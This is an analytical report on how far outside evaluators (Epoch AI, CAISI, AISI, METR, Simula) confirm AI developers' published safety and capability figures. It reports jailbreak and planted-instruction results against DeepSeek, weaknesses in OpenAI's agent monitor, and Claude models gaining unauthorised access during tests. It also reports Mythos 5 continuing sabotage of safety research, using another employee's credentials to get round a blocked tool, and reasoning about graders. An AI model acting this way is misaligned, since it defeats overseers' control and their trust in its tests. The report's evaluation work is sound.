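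Each company stood to gain if the other's models looked bad. Each had also developed its tests while working on its own models, so the tests may have suited those models better. Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 is therefore more convincing than its criticism of GPT-4o. Still, few other outsiders have a rival's skills and tools, and the exercise showed that two competitors could give each other enough access to run the tests.

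### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* on 30 September 2025. CAISI could test the models without permission from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, because the weights were public. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find.

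These figures compare one developer's models with another's. CAISI did not rerun a safety test that DeepSeek had published, so the 94% neither confirms nor contradicts any figure from DeepSeek. CAISI also tested the downloaded model, without any filters that DeepSeek might use in its own app. CAISI is part of a government that sees Chinese AI as a strategic rival, so readers may want a second source for the comparison. Anyone with the hardware can provide one, which would not be true if the model were closed.

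### AISI's cyber range and OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In December 2026, an outside test supported OpenAI's own judgement that its models were dangerous. That judgement concerned the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule this level out. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch in November.

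AISI tested both models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's earlier simulated networks contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the earlier networks, The Last Ones, in April, and GPT-5.5 was the second, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports.

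| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the "Critical" threshold. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) discloses test conditions that matter for interpreting the results. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with either model. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

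Turning the safeguards off was the right choice for testing what the model can do. The lack of defenders and the extra access weaken the evidence that the model can break into a hardened network, because both made the attack easier. It is hard to say how much easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, which suggests that the range was not trivial.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this one network. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, used in reverse, a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have at most about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But the model attacked the same network in every run, so the results don't show how often it would succeed against others. The count of 11 for GPT-6 Astra also excludes any unfinished runs.

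Zero Energy bears mainly on the second part of OpenAI's definition, carrying out an attack from start to finish. For the first part, finding unknown flaws in real systems, the best outside evidence comes from Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models. Its FrontierCyber suite uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
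|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

That is a large improvement, but a model that fails every Elite challenge doesn't sound like one that can exploit flaws of every severity in many hardened systems. Irregular's results don't contradict the Critical rating, because OpenAI's definition requires only one of its two parts to be true. But they mean that "AISI confirmed the Critical rating" is too strong. AISI found that the models could do roughly what the second part describes, in one simulated network with no defenders.

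OpenAI reported a rating and AISI reported a success rate on its own test, so there are no two numbers to reconcile. AISI's result is a fairly convincing replication, because AISI did not choose OpenAI's threshold and OpenAI did not build AISI's range. However, OpenAI controlled access to a version with its safeguards off, and AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy when it published. It expects to test other companies' models later.

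### What the cases have in common

Of the individual checks described here, only the first two in the table put a developer's score and an outsider's on the same benchmark.

| Case | Outsider and access | Developer's figure | Outsider's figure | Likeliest cause of any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Epoch AI, on the released model | Over 25% | About 10% | Larger budget in December; different model version |
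| gpt-oss models on MMLU | *Is GPT-OSS Good?*, on open models | 80.4–90.0% | 64% and 69% | The outsider's prompts or settings |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 models | Each other, through APIs with some safeguards relaxed | None for the same tests | Up to 70% of questions declined by Claude models, among others | Not comparable |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 under a jailbreak | CAISI, on downloaded weights | None for the same test | 94% of malicious requests answered | Not comparable |
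| GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability | AISI, on a pre-release version with safeguards off | "Critical" | 12 of 12 runs | No conflict |

None of these cases suggests that a developer made up a number. The most likely causes of both conflicts are ordinary differences in budget, model version or prompts, and in one conflict the outsider's result is more doubtful than the developer's. But the developer's score was higher in both, as Anthropic's was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond. We can't tell from these cases whether that is because developers are more skilled with their own models or because they chose set-ups that flattered them.

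They are also far from a random sample. Outside tests get into the news when a developer's score falls by more than half, but rarely when it holds up. Epoch AI checked eight developers' scores on GPQA Diamond and found no significant conflict. That check is therefore a better guide to ordinary practice than the o3 case, although it covered only one multiple-choice test.

The available cases also depend on what access outsiders had. Outsiders can always test open models and released products on public questions. To test a model before release or with its safeguards off, they need the developer's cooperation, which a developer expecting an embarrassing result could refuse. Early testing can also remove a disagreement before the public sees it, as when OpenAI replaced the GPT-6.2 Astra variant that had done badly on SecureBio's DNA-screening test.

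Outside testers have limits too. AISI is one of the most experienced testers outside the companies, and has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most of the work could resume. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during the pause, and AISI's Zero Energy result for that model came out three months later.

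The largest gap in the outside evidence concerns the figures in the safety chapters of system cards. Outsiders have attacked safeguards, measured dangerous skills and run their own tests of behaviour, sometimes with worrying results, but in none of the cases here did they reproduce a private safety test. For figures such as Anthropic's 94.67% harmless responses or its 6.5% attack success rate in the browser, the outside evidence can show how similar measurements have gone wrong, but it includes no independent measurement to compare with Anthropic's.

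## What outside reviewers can vouch for

When nobody has reproduced a developer's safety figure, readers often have to rely on a weaker check by an outsider. Developers may call any such check "external testing", although the work involved varies widely.

METR assessed three Anthropic models before release between June and September 2026, using a different mix of evidence each time. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks over ten business days. All three models could be called "externally evaluated", but most of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from Anthropic itself.

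### Six kinds of outside check

The table ranks six kinds of check by how much each can establish about a single published figure, with the strongest first.

| Check | What it can establish | Errors it could catch | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reproduction | The test, run as described, gives the published number | Wrong settings, lucky runs, arithmetic mistakes | Bad questions, a lenient grader, a model that recognises the test |
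| Staff embedded in the company | How the developer got the figure and what it left out | Selective reporting, unfavourable internal results | Anything they lack the time or permission to examine |
| Outsider's own test with deeper access | Whether the claim holds in a different test, for example with safeguards off | Weak elicitation, behaviour that filters normally hide | Mistakes in the developer's exact percentage |
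| Outsider's own test through the public interface | How the released product behaves | Exaggerated claims about the product | Weaknesses that the safeguards cover up |
| Document review | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | Gaps in the argument, miscounts, missing evidence | Data that the developer collected badly |
| Contractor running the developer's test | Someone else got the number by following instructions | Careless running, selective choice of runs | Every fault in the instructions |

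A full reproduction comes first because it is the only check that directly confirms the reported result. However, a rerun repeats any fault in the test itself, such as the errors in the original FrontierMath problems.

When a contractor runs the developer's test, there may be no second result to compare with the contractor's. The developer also chooses the settings. OpenAI misconfigured its HealthBench runs for GPT-6 Astra, and a contractor using the same configuration would have got the same wrong scores.

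Outsiders who write their own tests use new questions and a new grader, so they can expose faults that a rerun would repeat. But they test the model and its safeguards together when they use the public interface, and may not be able to tell whether the model or a safeguard stopped a harmful answer. Deeper access helps with this. For example, AISI had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, and Anthropic let METR see Mythos 5.1's reasoning.

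Better access can't make up for a test that is too easy. Mythos 5 did well enough on the 38 tasks that METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to set one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it also based that judgement on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

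Document review ranks low as a check on a single figure because the reviewer mostly takes the data as given. It is more useful for claims that rest on an argument. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in an internal survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but that it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR had also used its own measurements of Opus 4.6 in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage.

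Embedded staff can do several of these checks at once, but only on the questions they get to examine. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

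### Faults that both parties share

An outside check provides less protection if the developer and the outsider depend on the same faulty material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Using an outsider's test therefore doesn't protect a developer from errors in the test's design, and two organisations that use the same partner could make the same error and appear to confirm each other.

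Evaluation awareness can cause the same problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will behave well for outside reviewers as well as the developer.

Preparing for an outside check can expose errors before the outsider looks at anything. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

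### METR's October review

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much the reviewer's access matters. The report was published on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In the misalignment section, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

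*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses this argument for METR. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and kept all its conclusions.

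METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Jurkovic and colleagues based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

These findings are compatible. If a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is low even if nobody can show that it is aligned. But this reassurance weakens as models become more capable. METR's agreement therefore gives little support to Anthropic's safeguards, and it shouldn't be applied to later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

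The internal version of Anthropic's report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues at METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, but a reviewer with only the public report would have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring. METR could not check the underlying data for this review, so it could easily have missed a mistake in the test results that Anthropic summarised.

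Anthropic's veto over the review makes the favourable part of the verdict harder to interpret. A company has a motive to block damaging reviews, and readers may never learn how many it has blocked. Anthropic did allow some severe criticism, which suggests that it was not using the veto simply to protect its reputation.

### The November reviews

METR published two more documents on 5 November, after studying a different part of the risk report much more closely. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

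The first document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's own estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

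The October and November reviews cover different risks, so access can't explain every difference between them. METR's May review is a better comparison for the November one because both cover the same subject. In May, METR could say that Anthropic's survey was weak evidence and recommend that the company report better indicators. By November, it could examine internal data and make its own estimate.

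Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which the closer look also covered, was less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases fit 1.97, but only someone with the private figures could tell how close the factor was to two.

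METR could publish much less of its evidence this time. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

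Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where METR explicitly noted it.

Readers of the November assessment have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. This is a limitation because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, as METR acknowledges, and other experts who might have interpreted it differently can't see it. In October, METR knew much less about Anthropic, but readers could see its whole review.

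### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on each leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to providing this access whatever its competitors did, and cited as a precedent the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

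Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

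Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. It can't veto the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Clubic, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. These terms improve on those of the October review because Anthropic can no longer suppress an entire report. But redaction can still remove the evidence readers need to judge METR's conclusions, as it did in November.

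### Does access produce evidence?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make sure that outside reviewers' access produces useful results. For example, METR had extensive access for its November assessment, but outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR considered most important. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

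Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators the information and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Its reasons for some secrecy are reasonable, especially if the details would help competitors build more powerful models sooner. However, Anthropic decides what to redact, and outsiders can't tell whether each redaction was necessary. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check METR's interpretation without making the evidence public.

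In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra thinks outside scientists should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, and should be able to form their own views on difficult questions. Publishing evidence would also help companies copy each other's safety methods and make it easier to spot an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator. Cotra concedes that complete openness isn't possible. For example, when METR recently investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code.

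Cotra also thinks talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because most of these claims are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. On this view, evaluators should investigate the risks for themselves and produce new evidence, as METR did in its November assessment. In October, METR could say Anthropic's case was inadequate but could only offer a best guess about the risk, which supports Cotra's view.

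### METR's independence and authority

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The article came out a month before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access, but most of its objections still apply.

The strongest objection is about authority. Government bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR has only the access Anthropic agrees to give it. During the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. METR disclosed this, according to Bot Mutiny, but evidently could not make Anthropic continue. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its access to companies.

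On independence, Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the autumn assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

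These measures deal with money and known conflicts better than with friendships or shared assumptions. METR's record is mixed evidence of its independence. It has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic, including that the evidence in two risk reports was inadequate. But it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in its May, October and November reviews. It also agreed in an earlier review, described in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, for which Anthropic gave it an unredacted report and let it question many parts of the company. METR may have agreed because the risk was low each time. Readers will learn more about its independence if it ever disagrees with one of Anthropic's overall ratings.

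The objection about staffing is harder to assess. Two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks comes to about half a year's work for one person. With that much work, METR was able to challenge an important claim, but it couldn't have examined every figure in a system card of more than 200 pages.

### Questions to ask about any outside check

Readers can usually tell what an outside check can support by asking a few questions. The examples come from METR's work with Anthropic in 2026.

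| Question | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which claim did the check cover? | A check of one claim may reveal nothing about the others | METR's work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with Anthropic's policy thresholds or to assess the model's alignment |
| Who chose the tests? | A developer can steer an outsider away from its weak points | METR picked the tasks it ran on Mythos 5, but Anthropic dropped the planned check of computing power |
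| Who paid? | An evaluator may not want to lose a client | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, but used free tokens |
| What access did the evaluator have, and for how long? | A short test may miss rare or hidden problems | Ten business days through the API for Opus 5.5; eleven weeks inside the company for the autumn assessment |
| Who could block or change the report? | Readers may see only what the developer accepts | Anthropic could veto the October review, redact the November ones and edit the summary for Opus 5.5 |
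| Did the evaluator see the raw results? | Summaries can hide grading mistakes and selective reporting | For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on scores and answers that Anthropic supplied |

Readers should look for the answers on the evaluator's own site as well as in the system card. METR's pages on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 begin with a note that METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. A reader who finds only praise in such a summary should check whether the evaluator has published a longer report that the developer could not edit.

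## How much to trust a figure no one else has checked

No outside evaluator has reported on most figures in a system card, so readers have only the developer's word for them. How much a figure should change readers' minds depends on how much more likely the developer would be to publish it if the claim behind it were true than if the claim were false. If the developer would have published the same figure either way, it is not evidence for the claim.

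### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon, however skilfully they ask, and a reader thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. The developer then reports that the model passed its test. In this example, the developer has a made-up 95% chance of reporting a pass if the claim is true and a made-up 60% chance if it is false.

Suppose developers tested 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones, and reported passes for 95 of the safe models and 60 of the unsafe ones. Of those 155 passes, 95 would belong to safe models, so a reported pass should raise a reader's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to about 61%. If an outsider instead ran a harder test that 90% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones passed, 90 of the 110 passes would belong to safe models, and a pass should raise that confidence from 50% to about 82%.

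In general, the odds that a claim is true after a report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the chance of the report if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false. The table also covers failures, assuming that each tester always reports either a pass or a failure.

| Report | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 90% |
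|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports a pass | 95/60 ≈ 1.6 | 61% | 93% |
| Outsider reports a pass | 90/20 = 4.5 | 82% | 98% |
| Developer reports a failure | 5/40 ≈ 0.13 | 11% | 53% |
| Outsider reports a failure | 10/80 ≈ 0.13 | 11% | 53% |

With these numbers, a failure is equally strong evidence whoever reports it. A pass from the developer is much weaker evidence than a pass from the outsider, almost entirely because the developer's test passes 60% of unsafe models and the outsider's passes 20%. If the developer's test also passed only 20%, its pass would be slightly stronger evidence than the outsider's.

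Nobody has measured these rates for the tests in a real system card, so readers have to estimate them. Weak attacks, lenient graders and recognisable tests all help unsafe models pass. A harder test of the same subject can show how much an easy one misses. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 gave harmless answers to 99.67% of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, but responded appropriately from start to finish in only 54% of longer conversations on the same subject. The two tests have different scoring rules, but a model can evidently score almost 100% on single messages and still do badly in conversation, so the 99.67% is very weak evidence about conversations.

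A figure is also easier to trust if the test behind it has sometimes given a bad result. Anthropic's browser test recorded a 24.7% attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with safeguards on, so the test can detect a weak defence. If every model has passed a test, the models may all be safe, or the test may be unable to detect the problem.

### How choosing results weakens them

Developers decide which tests to run, which results to publish and which to put in the summary. These choices can mislead readers even if every number is correct.

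Suppose a developer runs five independent tests, each as good as the outsider's test in the example, and publishes only the best result. An unsafe model will pass at least one of them 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and a safe model almost always will. A published pass should therefore raise a reader's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to only about 60%, but a reader who doesn't know about the other four tests would raise it to 82%.

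*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 183 later sources, 152 of which came entirely from outsiders. It scored each report on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the labour of content moderators. Scores ranged from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.72, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.62.

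These scores measure how much detail a report gives, not whether its results are right. The comparison also favours third parties, because a third-party paper was sampled for evaluating one of the seven subjects, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it left out.

The changes within single companies are harder to dismiss. Meta's reports scored 3 on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, 1 for Llama 3, and 0 for Llama 3.2 and 3.3. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023, although companies had already shown they could report them.

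Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who work for developers. One said of environmental reporting that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad", so they report nothing. Another said companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The interviewees were anonymous and aren't a representative sample, but their accounts fit the pattern in the reports. Developers also have innocent reasons for not reporting, such as the lack of good methods for measuring privacy.

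The study doesn't cover dangerous capabilities such as hacking or help with weapons, where developers face more pressure to publish. But it suggests readers should notice when a company stops reporting something it used to report.

### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

A developer can also publish a bad result where few people will see it. For its document review, Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) compared the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

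Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results because they depend on internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. Simula also criticised Anthropic for using a safeguard that made the model worse at some advanced tasks and not telling users. Customers who don't know about such a safeguard can't tell whether a published score applies to the product they are using. Two days after release, Anthropic announced that it had changed its safeguard against work on building rival models. The safeguard now passes such requests to an older model, and Anthropic's apps notify the user.

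Simula's complaint that a reassuring headline played down safety regressions concerns three results. The card gives the underlying rates.

| Measure | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Prominence in the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued sabotaging safety research, in AISI's test (lower is better) | 14% | 2% | 1% | In the alignment chapter's key findings, without the rates |
| Successful browser attacks, safeguards off (lower is better) | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% | Missing from the executive summary |
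| Appropriate conversations about self-harm, no system prompt (higher is better) | 54% | 70% | 61% | In the executive summary, without the rates |

Simula describes the first result as Mythos 5 being about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research. That figure compares it with Mythos Preview, which had a rate of 2%. Mythos 5 is about fourteen times as likely to do so as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which each had a rate of 1%.

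AISI explains that this test begins with reasoning and actions in which sabotage of safety research has already started, and measures what the model does next. Simula's summary leaves out that starting point. When AISI let Mythos 5 begin the work itself, the model did not compromise the research at all. Repeating "seven times as likely to compromise safety research" without mentioning that the sabotage had already started gives the impression that the model did so unprompted.

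The result is still worrying. AISI calls the increase noteworthy because a model could begin misbehaving in real use and then continue. But its statement in the card omits the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. AISI also says it is uncertain what the finding means for the risk in practice.

The 16-point decline on self-harm is less certain than it looks in the table. Anthropic gives margins of ±14 points for Mythos 5 and ±13 for Mythos Preview. Even if these are 95% intervals, the decline is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be chance. Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and found the newer model slightly weaker, which is some further evidence of a decline. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96% of conversations.

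Simula's complaint about the headline is partly fair. Anthropic's launch post said that the level of misaligned behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", and readers could not have guessed the 14% from that. But Anthropic did mention the decline on self-harm in the card's executive summary and published AISI's criticism at length in the body.

These criticisms are not a reason to trust Anthropic's rivals more, because Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and similar limits on reproducibility in the OpenAI and Google cards. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about contamination and comparisons with competitors, but says Anthropic has stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data.

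### Why a developer's figure deserves some credit

Developers can examine things that outsiders can't. For the June card, Anthropic studied the activity inside the model as well as its answers. This activity sometimes indicated that the model represented an action as wrong while taking it. Anthropic also found signs of internal reasoning about how a grader would judge the model, which almost never appeared in the model's written reasoning. An outsider who could read only the text would have missed this.

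Anthropic also has more material to search. It monitors most use of Mythos 5 inside the company, and found that the model tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Its automated audit ran about 2,900 investigations of each model. Even AISI needed special access from Anthropic to make its tests more realistic. Developers are also often better at elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do.

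Results that embarrass the developer deserve the most trust. A company has little reason to invent them, and it has probably looked hard for mistakes before publishing. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of malicious requests in a coding test, compared with 95.24% for Opus 4.8. It also published a transcript in which the model was blocked from a tool for security reasons, noted that using another employee's credentials was "ethically questionable", and then used them. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had raised its rating of misalignment risk because recent incidents had made it less certain.

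Readers can't always tell which results are against a developer's interest. A high hacking score is a warning about misuse, but the developer can also use it to advertise a powerful model to investors and to customers who defend computer networks. An alarming capability figure therefore deserves less automatic trust than an admission that the safeguards got worse. Even when a developer is honest about one weakness, a reassuring figure elsewhere in the card may still be wrong.

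### What the law adds

Developers now also face legal penalties for some false claims. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers of the most advanced and expensive models. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.law, requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can do this in a system card. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

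The Act prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Both rules make an exception for developers that spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds at the time.

California's attorney general enforces the Act, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. Legislators had reduced it from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The stricter duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for those companies. Damage to a company's reputation might be a stronger deterrent.

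The rules on false statements also cover only some of the figures in a system card. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The rules could therefore cover a false claim about help with biological weapons, but probably not a wrong figure for conversations about self-harm, though other laws on deceptive business practices might apply. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

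Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, as Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) note in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Developers can choose to show compliance through the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards. The Act as adopted in 2024 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving regulators incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. For a large company, this could be far more than California's penalty. However, the provision on misleading information concerns what a company tells regulators, so it may not cover a misleading sentence in a public system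 card.

These laws make it riskier for developers to invent results, which is a reason to trust their figures somewhat more. The laws do less about selective reporting, because a developer that picks a flattering test can argue that it acted in good faith, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to reproduce the result. A ban on misleading statements may even encourage companies to say less, although the duty to publish summaries limits how much they can leave out.

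### Would the card look different if the model were unsafe?

A company could build an unsafe model without realising it. It would test the model, find some problems, retrain it and test it again, then release it once the results were good enough. Its system card would contain good results and might look much like the card of a company whose model is safe.

This objection is serious because it can hold even if no one lies. Repeated testing and retraining can remove a problem, but it can also produce a model that behaves well only in situations like the tests. A model that can recognise tests might pass them all and behave differently elsewhere. In the worked example, this would raise the chance that an unsafe model passes from 60% towards 100%, so a pass would provide almost no evidence that the model is safe.

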